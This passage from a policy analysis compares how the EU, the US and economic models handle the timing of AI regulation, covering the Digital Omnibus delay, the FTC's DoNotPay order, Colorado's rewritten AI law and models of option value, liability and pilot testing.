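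The standards were late partly because of how European standards are written. Committees of experts work towards consensus and then put each draft to a public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC were working in ten areas at once, and the draft standard on quality management reached its public enquiry only in October 2025, ten months before the Annex III duties were due to begin. In spring 2026 the University of Turku thought the full set was unlikely to be ready before late 2026. The work was also unfamiliar, because product standards usually deal with physical safety and these also had to cover discrimination and other violations of rights. The Commission had no common specifications ready as a fallback.

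The slowness of national governments is harder to explain. Each had to give a body the power to supervise AI and find staff who understood it. In May 2026, nine months after the governance rules began to apply, the Commission reported that countries were still choosing their authorities. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that the EU's model depends on coordination and adequate institutional capacity, and the Act couldn't create that capacity by setting a deadline.

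### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed a fix on November 19, 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its most interesting idea was a movable start date for the duties for Annex III systems. They would start six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and other support existed, and no later than December 2, 2027.

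The Council agreed its position on March 13, 2026, and Parliament followed on March 26. They then negotiated a common text, which Parliament adopted on June 16 and the Council on June 29. It appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

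The final law replaced the movable date with fixed ones.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for Annex III uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| A sandbox in every country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for generators already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

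Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, and the recitals give legal certainty as a reason for the new ones. But the movable date was more adaptive, since the duties could have started earlier if the standards had been finished early. Under the final text, the duties begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist, unless legislators amend the law again.

The Omnibus also relaxed the requirement that companies ensure their staff know enough about AI. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. China's regulator softened its draft measures on generative AI in the same way. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028. Smaller firms got simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Notified bodies already approved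 under product-safety law can temporarily assess AI in products covered by that law, but must apply for full approval by January 28, 2028. Legislators also added a ban on "nudification" apps.

For the hiring tool, however, almost nothing changed except the date. Its provider still has to manage risks, check data, write the technical file and carry out its own assessment.

### The revision lag

The length of the revision lag depends on when the evidence against the old timetable is considered sufficient. The first clear sign that the timetable wouldn't work came on August 2, 2025, when the governance rules began to apply while many national authorities were still missing. The Omnibus entered into force 359 days later, or just under 12 months. Measured from the Commission's proposal, the first formal admission of the problem, the lag was 250 days, or about eight months.

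Twelve months is the better figure because the proposal was a response to evidence. It may still be too low, since the people writing the standards must have known earlier that they were behind.

China's regulator softened its generative AI measures in only three months, but it was editing its own draft, while the EU had to pass an amendment to a law through two legislative bodies. Even allowing for that, the EU is slow to bring rules into force. The duties on hiring tools will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, whereas none of China's five rules took longer than a year.

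### A rigid law or a timely correction?

Those who see the delay as the failure of a rigid law have good evidence. Legislators wrote the dates into the Act, so when preparations slipped, changing the dates took a full legislative procedure. None of the Act's own mechanisms for adapting moved them. Planned adaptation would also require the revision to respond to new knowledge about harm, but legislators acted because the institutions were unready.

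China published its test thresholds for chatbots six months after its generative AI measures took effect, and companies complied with vague duties in the meantime. The EU could have done the same, but its large fines and independent courts would have made unclear duties riskier for companies than they were in China.

The opposite view is that a legislature noticed a mistake and corrected it before it did much damage. The timing supports this, because no provider had to certify a hiring tool without standards, and no authority had to enforce rules that it couldn't yet interpret. According to the University of Turku, Parliament and the Council also reinstated some obligations that the Commission had wanted to simplify. But companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing over those that had waited, so the next deadline will be a little less credible.

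Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU's changes to the Act are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy Brussels more time. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that a later date doesn't alter those demands. The core requirements did survive almost intact, but nobody can know from experience yet whether they are excessive, because no company has had to meet them.

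Other critics see the Commission's proposal as a retreat from rights. When the proposal came out, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, called it a strategy to "deregulate to accelerate" (Euronews, 2025). He warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan, or raise their insurance premium because of their predicted health, without their knowledge or consent. EU discrimination and data-protection law still applies to such cases. But the lender's duty to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and the provider's duty to look for bias before selling it, won't apply until December 2027. Applicants who don't know that a model was involved will find it hard to use the older laws.

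The sixteen-month postponement also has a lasting effect because it lets more products qualify for an exemption. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling the same model without further certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an unaltered 2027 hiring tool indefinitely. Software changes often, so many providers will eventually lose the exemption, but the rule favours those that leave old models unchanged.

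Raposo and Norwood can therefore both be partly right. Providers face the same requirements as before, and the public waits longer for protection, which some older products may never have to offer. The evidence favors the view that the change to the timetable was a timely correction. The content of the duties has not been tested, and the EU, like China, has yet to show that it can repair an AI rule that has worked badly in use.

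The preparations for December 2027 will test the Act's rigidity better than the first delay did. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product law by August 1, 2027, and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, three months before hiring tools come under the rules. If those documents or the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing unclear duties and postponing them again.

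## The United States: sector law, courts, states and markets

A company in the United States can usually start selling a chatbot or a hiring tool without federal approval, because American law has no general requirement like China's filing or the EU's conformity assessment. Some products, such as many medical devices, need approval under older laws. Otherwise, control comes mostly through remedies applied after the fact, under federal and state laws that predate commercial AI. The few federal statutes aimed at AI are narrow, such as the 2025 law on intimate images published without consent.

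### Who can act, and on what proof

| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection (Federal Trade Commission Act) | Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | Months if the company settles, often years if it fights |
| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Rejected applicants, financial regulators, the Justice Department | Discrimination, or a refusal without specific reasons | The lender normally has 30 days to answer an application; a lawsuit can take years |
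| Employment (Civil Rights Act of 1964) | Workers and applicants, who must first complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Deliberate discrimination, or a test that screens out a protected group without a business need | 180 or 300 days to complain, usually up to 180 more for the agency, then often years in court |
| Product safety (Consumer Product Safety Act) | The Consumer Product Safety Commission | A defect that could seriously injure people | Weeks or months if the maker agrees to a recall, years if it doesn't |
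| Product liability | The injured person or their family | A defect, an injury and a causal link between them | Often several years to a verdict |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general and, in most states, customers | Much the same as the FTC | Months to years |
| New state AI laws | The legislature, then usually the attorney general | Breach of a duty that the law lists | Up to two years or more before the duties begin |
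| Insurance and reputation | Insurers, customers, journalists | Nothing that would satisfy a court | Days for a scandal, the next renewal for a policy |

Most legal routes depend on someone noticing that a product has harmed them. Credit law makes this easier because lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and an odd reason can expose a faulty model. Rejected job applicants normally get no explanation. Proving that a hiring tool discriminates without intent also requires data on everyone it ranked, which only the employer and the software company have.

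Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his case, but no court had yet decided whether the software discriminated. Private suits like his now matter more because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination.

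In a product liability suit, the plaintiff must identify a defect in a system whose answers vary, and then show that the defect caused the injury. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product. Families have still brought such suits over companion chatbots. A separate highway-safety agency handles vehicle recalls.

An insurer that expects claims can raise its price, exclude AI from a policy or require tests without proof of fault, which amounts to a private ex ante rule. But insurers rely heavily on past claims to set prices, and new AI products have few. Bad publicity puts pressure on companies faster, but only over harms that customers hear about.

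### The robot lawyer, from complaint to remedy

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that wrote legal documents and gave advice, and advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC announced a complaint charging that the company had not tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

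DoNotPay agreed to settle without admitting or denying the charges, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. After receiving five public comments on the proposed order, the FTC's commissioners voted 5-0 on January 16, 2025 to make it final. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. It also barred the company from advertising that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had enough evidence.

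The FTC only had to show that the company had made claims it could not support, not that the chatbot had given anyone bad advice. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, as strong precaution does, but only for what the seller advertises, so a company can reduce what it must prove by claiming less.

The response lag was about four months, as short as for the quickest of China's five rules, although the order binds only one company rather than a whole industry, as a Chinese rule does. Detection was slower, as some customers had subscribed as early as 2021, up to three years before the FTC made its charges public. However, the FTC used a general law against a product that the EU's high-risk list probably does not cover. The list includes AI that helps judges, but not legal advice sold to consumers, so a European regulator would also have had to use ordinary consumer law.

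### Federal policy since 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to act on AI safety, security and civil rights, and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and within days ordered a new plan to remove barriers to AI development. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, which Prabhakar and colleagues group under innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. The federal government's main guide to managing AI risks is still in place, but companies follow it voluntarily.

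Both presidents could act quickly because neither needed a vote in Congress. The change also affected individual cases. The FTC charged Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, on the day it announced the DoNotPay complaint. In December 2025, under a new chairman, the FTC cited the Action Plan in setting aside its order against Rytr, but the order against DoNotPay stayed in force.

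### The fight over pre-emption

The federal government had little binding policy on AI, so the states became the main source of new rules, and the Trump administration tried to stop them. Congress can expressly pre-empt state laws. A court can also infer that a federal law overrides a state law, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress intended. A president can't override state law by executive order alone.

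Congress turned the administration down first. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and an attempt to add it to a defense bill also failed, as Moriarty (2026), a lawyer who advised the previous FTC chair, recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave several agencies work to do:

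- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband money.
- The FTC had 90 days to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard once Commerce published its list.

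The order also called for a bill to pre-empt state laws, except those on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

The task force started in January 2026, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). But the FTC and Commerce missed their March 11 deadlines, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported, and in June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still waiting for the Commerce list.

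The FTC published a proposed statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. It argued that a state law forcing a company to make its model less accurate would also force the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. Moriarty points out that a company could obey both laws by telling customers what it had done to the model. He adds that the FTC did not identify any state law that conflicts with its statute. The statement may even increase the burden on AI companies, because it treats their marketing as an implied promise of unbiased answers. A future commission could apply the same reasoning to users' privacy.

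In March 2026 the White House also sent Congress a four-page legislative framework. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as nonbinding. The framework combines child safety and other protections with limited pre-emption of state law, and warns against vague standards and open-ended liability. A draft by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn differed from it on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

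In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The expiry date would make Congress revisit the question much sooner than a ten-year moratorium would. But while state laws were blocked, states would produce none of the experience Congress would need for its review.

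LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that members who want heavy regulation will have to settle for a light version, because Trump can veto anything else. This points to either a compromise or more stalemate, and a stalemate would leave the states in charge.

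### Colorado passes a law and cuts it back

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad AI law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations". The law covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance, among other things. Developers and the businesses using their tools had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and businesses also had to run risk-management programs and assess the tools' impact. These duties were similar to those in the EU's high-risk tier. As in the EU, the start date was pushed back, in Colorado's case from February to June 30, 2026.

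Attempts to amend Colorado's AI bias law in 2025 failed. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on April 24, arguing that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted tools designed to increase diversity. This was the administration's first move in court against a state's AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement after both sides asked to suspend the case's deadlines. He did not rule on the constitutional claims.

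Senators then introduced a replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14 after the Senate passed it 34-1 and the House 57-6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new duties begin on January 1, 2027.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains. The developer of a hiring tool must instead give employers documentation on its intended uses, training data and known limits. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the tool's role in plain language. Rejected applicants can ask for corrections to their data and for a human to reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, who until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix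 any violation that can be fixed.

Colorado has moved from preventing harm towards telling people about it. Applicants will learn that software helped to reject them, which should shorten the time it takes to detect individual mistakes. But nobody has to check whether the tool rejects one group more often than another.

The details are still in dispute. In an interim draft of October 6, the attorney general proposed presuming that a tool influenced a decision whenever the decision matches the tool's output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption would apply even when a reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. He also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect, whereas the attorney general has offered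 only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. As in the EU, companies may get the details only shortly before they have to comply.

Polis and the technology industry wanted changes to the first law from the day he signed it, so the revision lag, counted from that day, was almost exactly two years, about twice the EU's. The law never applied, so there was no evidence of how it worked. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation, and cites Trump's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay as signs of that concern. China's 2023 draft, the EU's timetable and Colorado's law were all revised before any company had to follow them.

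### Waiting for the evidence

Supporters of the American system argue that rules should follow evidence. An agency or court deals with a real product and a specific complaint, so it should rarely restrict something harmless. The order against DoNotPay did not restrict other legal chatbots. But a system that rarely restricts harmless products can still miss many harms, and a settlement without an admission gives later courts little to rely on.

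State laws also let the country try several rules at once, and a bad rule in one state does less damage than a bad national rule. The Trump administration objects that companies face 50 sets of rules, which is hardest on start-ups. That burden is real, but the more serious weakness is that these experiments seldom produce comparable results. Colorado replaced its main AI law before the law had produced any results. The state's separate chatbot law, which will require operators to report each year on how well their safeguards work, comes closer to IRGC's planned adaptation.

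Critics object that under this system someone usually has to be harmed before anyone acts. Defenders reply that fraud and discrimination are illegal from a product's first day on sale, so the threat of lawsuits prevents some harm. Large damages make that threat credible, but $193,000 would probably not deter a big company. The EU doesn't yet protect job applicants any better, because it has postponed its own requirements for hiring tools.

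The difficulty of proof is a stronger objection, especially for harms spread thinly across many people. American plaintiffs can use discovery to demand a company's internal records before trial, while Chinese courts are only starting to penalize companies that withhold records. But discovery is expensive, and judges usually allow it only after a plaintiff has shown a plausible case. A rejected applicant who has seen none of the data may be unable to do that.

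Critics also say that policy reverses with elections, as the Rytr case shows. The reply is that the statutes stay the same and the states can act when federal agencies won't. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented when the commission referred a complaint about Snap to the Justice Department. Moriarty notes that around the same time the attorneys general of Utah, Texas and Arkansas took action against Snap over claims that its chatbot was safe for children. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's order. Pre-empting state laws without setting a federal standard would therefore weaken state regulation, the part of the system that depends least on who is president.

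## What formal models say about when to regulate

Whether remedies after the fact are enough, as American law mostly assumes, depends on how fast people learn about a harm, whether they can undo it, and whether the company responsible would pay for it. Economists have built formal models of these questions since the 1970s. The models can't show which of the three systems is best, because their results depend on numbers nobody knows for AI, but they help identify which numbers matter most.

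To illustrate the models, suppose that a new AI product is safe with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1, and nobody yet knows which. A safe product brings society a benefit of 10 a year (in millions of dollars, say), and a harmful one causes a loss of 40 a year until someone withdraws it. The totals below cover ten years, ignore interest and are expected values, meaning averages weighted by probability.

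### Option value and irreversibility

Suppose first that nobody can withdraw the product after its release. Releasing it now is worth 5 a year on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40), or 50 over ten years. Waiting two years and then releasing it regardless is worth only 40. But if researchers can find out during those two years whether the product is harmful, the government can then choose to release it only if it is safe. In that case, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 × 8 = 72.

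The chance to learn before committing adds 32 to the value of waiting, an amount economists call quasi-option value. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from the French economist Claude Henry, who published a similar result the same year. Even a government that doesn't mind risk and cares only about average outcomes should sometimes hold back from a step it can't reverse.

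An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The opportunity to learn is the most doubtful of these for AI. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the development went ahead. That is plausible for a chatbot's factual errors, which researchers can study in a laboratory, but much less so for harms that depend on how millions of people respond to a product, because a ban would also prevent the use that could reveal them.

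Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* whether the prospect of better science should make society more cautious today. In their model, people consume a product over two periods, and the damage comes in the second period and depends on total consumption. Greenhouse gases work roughly like this, and so do sexual deepfakes, because old copies stay online as new ones appear.

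Better information has two opposite effects in this model. It lets people match their later consumption to the real danger, which leaves them better off on average and so less willing to hold back now. But it also makes their later exposure depend on news that may be very good or very bad, and this extra uncertainty gives them a reason to hold back.

Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. In a standard special case, this means relative risk aversion must be below one. Estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100, so economic theory alone can't establish that expecting better evidence is a reason for precaution.

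Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution but doesn't always settle it. In one simulation, with risk aversion set at 0.5, better information reduced the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4. When people could not reverse their early consumption, the best level fell below 2. With risk aversion set at 2, better information raised early consumption if people could reverse it, and had no consistent effect if they couldn't. Gollier and Treich (2012) later concluded in *Option Value and Precaution* that, because of these other effects, option value gives precaution only a weak economic basis. Their objection applies only to the argument from option value, since a large expected harm can justify a restriction whether or not better evidence is on the way.

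Rules can be hard to reverse too. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that governments rarely remove regulations, so they should also value the option of waiting before they regulate. This argument is weaker when the revision lag is short, because a rule that officials actually review every two years commits a government to much less than a permanent one. However, McCray and colleagues found few rules like that.

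### When liability is enough

A government that waits to regulate can still make companies pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied when that threat is enough. In the model of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, each company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care reduces the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. Each company knows how much harm, *h*, its own accident would cause, but the regulator knows only how such harms vary across companies. The best outcome for society is for each company to minimize

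*x + p(x) × h*

A company that faces only liability will instead minimize

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the probability that victims sue, and *y* is the value of the company's assets. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it counts the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. If a start-up with assets of $10 million makes a product that could cause $100 million of harm, and there is an even chance that nobody sues, the start-up will take only as much care as if the harm were $5 million.

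A safety standard that applies before any accident avoids this problem, but the regulator has to set the same standard for every company. The best single standard suits the company of average risk, so it is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. Regulation is therefore better than liability if suits are unlikely, if companies have few assets, or if their risks are similar. Liability alone is enough if suits are certain and every company can pay in full.

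Between these extremes, Shavell finds it best to use both liability and regulation, with a lower standard than if regulation stood alone. The more dangerous companies will take more care than the standard requires because they fear being sued. If liability is very weak, it adds nothing. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) adds administrative costs to the comparison and concludes that hazards to health and the environment usually call for direct rules.

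On this reasoning, hiring tools need some prior rules. Large software companies can afford to pay damages, but rejected applicants seldom have enough information to sue, so *q* is low. Colorado's new disclosure duty should raise *q* a little. A small company with a companion chatbot, by contrast, could go bankrupt before compensating its victims. Liability works better where the harm is obvious and the company is rich, as when a large carmaker's automated vehicle hits someone.

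Shavell also considers dangers that only the regulator can assess. If companies underestimate them, they take even less care under liability, which strengthens the case for a standard. An agency that collects incident reports from many companies could learn about such dangers before any single company does. This is a good argument for the EU's incident reports once they begin.

### Models of AI adoption

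*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI, whereas in the older models a government decides about one product or one kind of accident. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The damage is greater if the technology is more capable.

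Society learns by watching whether the disaster happens. In the authors' numerical example, the initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. By their updating formula, 20 years without a disaster reduces the probability to about 8%, and 40 years reduces it to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology when

*gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector cannot switch back*

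In this formula, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would appear if one is coming, and *η* is the probability that the sector would be unable to abandon the technology. As *μ* falls, more sectors pass the test. Adoption should therefore start in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and accelerate later.

In the example, full adoption on the best path takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth calls for slower adoption in the model for two reasons. The potential damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output gained,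 faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

Those decades are not a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they assumed that half of the sectors could not switch back. In their model, society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, a limit that Hanemann noted in Arrow and Fisher's work. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early adoption, or that it might increase the risk, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

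The model better supports regulating some uses of AI more strictly than others. In it, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption without changing its order, so a sector that is profitable for companies but dangerous for the public could still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt AI when they choose and barring the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised tests. They see the model as support for the EU's risk tiers, and say such policies should change as AI becomes more capable and people learn more about its risks.

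### Testing, liability and disagreement about risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, first concluded that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. If tests were cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. Shavell similarly argued for combining regulation with liability.

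The three economists reached a different result in the May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The new model has two periods. In the first, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone or beta test it on a limited number of users. A test with more users is more likely to produce useful information. In the second period, the developer can release the algorithm widely or withdraw it.

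Developers in this model are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. If everyone agreed about the risks, holding developers liable for the harm they caused would lead them to test and release exactly as much as society wanted. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so liability hardly restrains it, and one that sees no risk will always release. A tax paid in advance could correct for optimism only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic because pessimists would pay less.

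Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a rule in two stages:

1. The regulator allows full release if the expected harm is small enough. Otherwise, it limits the algorithm to a set number of test users.
2. After the test, the regulator either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

The rule works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe and developers can't pay for all the harm. The case for it is stronger if users underestimate the harm to themselves, such as the harm from relying too heavily on a chatbot, because they will pay more for the product than it is worth to them. The developer then has even less reason to limit its release. Some developers limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, but in their model developers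 test on more people, and withdraw less often, than is best for society.

The rule stops being useful if even the first release is irreversible, because the regulator can't act on what a test reveals and must either allow the product or forbid it. But the three economists note in their review of other models that the chance to learn from use can justify faster diffusion when society can reverse adoption.

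This result depends heavily on whether the regulator's estimate of the risk is right, because Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by that estimate. If the developers' estimate is closer to the truth, the two-stage rule delays useful products, and the delay still counts as a success in the model. They acknowledge that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and victims can collect damages.

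They also describe the EU as closer to their rule and the US as closer to liability. The comparison is only partly right, because the EU lets most high-risk providers assess themselves and doesn't require a limited trial before general release. China reviews public chatbots before launch but doesn't require companies to try them on a small number of users first.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, relax the assumption that a regulator can predict what developers will learn. They find that the policy that performs best in the worst case combines a fixed fee with a hard limit on how far a developer can go. Below the limit the developer pays nothing extra, so it can respond freely to bad news. The limit guards against a developer that becomes slightly more confident with each accident-free year and keeps going when society would prefer it to stop. A tax that rises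 steadily with development can fail very badly in that situation. The regulator should move the limit only as its own assessment of the risk changes, which makes its expertise valuable.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a society that learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. In their model, the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how fast the technology can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later. Slow expansion also gives governments and researchers time to reduce the technology's harm.

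The speed limit is the clearest theoretical case for adaptive regulation, and it is both strict and revisable. The regulator's later wishes matter, as the EU showed when its legislators postponed the duties for hiring tools just before they were due to begin. But to enforce a speed limit, a regulator must measure how far each technology has spread and keep every developer below the cap. Economists are still working on such questions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) deals with the pace of AI development, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) with the division of computing power.

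### A worked example over ten years

The product from the start of this section can also illustrate the differences between three policies, this time with a government that can withdraw a harmful product. *L* is the detection lag in years. For simplicity, the example assumes that someone documents the harm on the first day and that the government withdraws the product as soon as it makes an official finding. In practice, *L* would also have to include the response lag.

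| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of perfect testing, then release if safe | 0.9 × 10 × 8 | 72 |
| One-year pilot at a tenth of full scale that always detects harm | (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) + 0.9 × 10 × 9 | 81.5 |
| Immediate release | 0.9 × 10 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 × *L* | 90 − 4*L* |

Immediate release is better than the pilot only if *L* is under about 2.1 years, and better than testing only if *L* is under 4.5 years. If the probability of harm is 0.2 instead of 0.1, these limits fall to one year and two years, respectively. For some DoNotPay customers, the total lag was more than three years. With a lag that long, immediate release would be worth about 77, less than the pilot would be but more than two years of testing.

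A real pilot can miss harm. If it does so with probability *m*, and a missed harm continues for three years after general release, the pilot is worth 81.5 − 12*m*. Immediate release with the same three-year lag is worth 78, so the pilot is worse when *m* exceeds about 0.29.

A pilot can easily be that unreliable. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a pilot with 10,000 users has a 37% chance of including no victim. The pilot would need about 12,300 users to reduce that chance to 29%, and someone would still have to notice the victim and identify the cause. Pilots may also run in places that are unusually favorable to the product.

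Some harm continues after a product is withdrawn. Suppose a harmful product at full scale also causes a permanent loss, *K*, no matter how soon the government withdraws it, and a pilot at a tenth of the scale causes a tenth of that loss. The next table assumes a detection lag of one year, both for immediate release and for harm that a pilot misses.

| Policy | *K* = 0 | *K* = 100 | *K* = 400 | *K* = 1,000 |
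|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | **86** | 76 | 46 | −14 |
| Pilot that always detects harm | 81.5 | **80.5** | **77.5** | 71.5 |
| Pilot that misses harm 20% of the time | 80.7 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 52.7 |
| Two years of perfect testing | 72 | 72 | 72 | **72** |

Without a permanent loss, immediate release is best because the government corrects its mistake quickly. A perfect pilot becomes better once *K* exceeds 50, which is five years of benefits from a safe product. Testing is better than the perfect pilot only when *K* exceeds 950, but it is better than the imperfect pilot once *K* exceeds about 311. The best policy therefore depends as much on the quality of the pilot as on the size of the permanent loss. These thresholds are based on average outcomes, so a public that strongly dislikes the risk of a disaster should move to the safer policies at lower values of *K*.

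The example has so far assumed that tests never reject a safe product. If they wrongly reject one safe product in ten and nobody corrects the mistake, the value of testing falls from 72 to 64.8. If officials discover the mistake and release the product a year later, the value falls only to 71.1, so quick revision recovers most of the loss.

### What the models leave out

The governments in most of these models try to do what is best for society, but real officials also have to win elections. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, a model in which decision-makers differ in their optimism, finds that elected decision-makers apply precaution less often than would be best for society. It also finds that precaution is more common when the same person makes both the early and the later decision. The US fits that condition poorly, because its AI policy changed with the president.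 Politics can also make officials more cautious, because false alarms are harder to spot than missed harms. Guerreiro and colleagues add that large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves.

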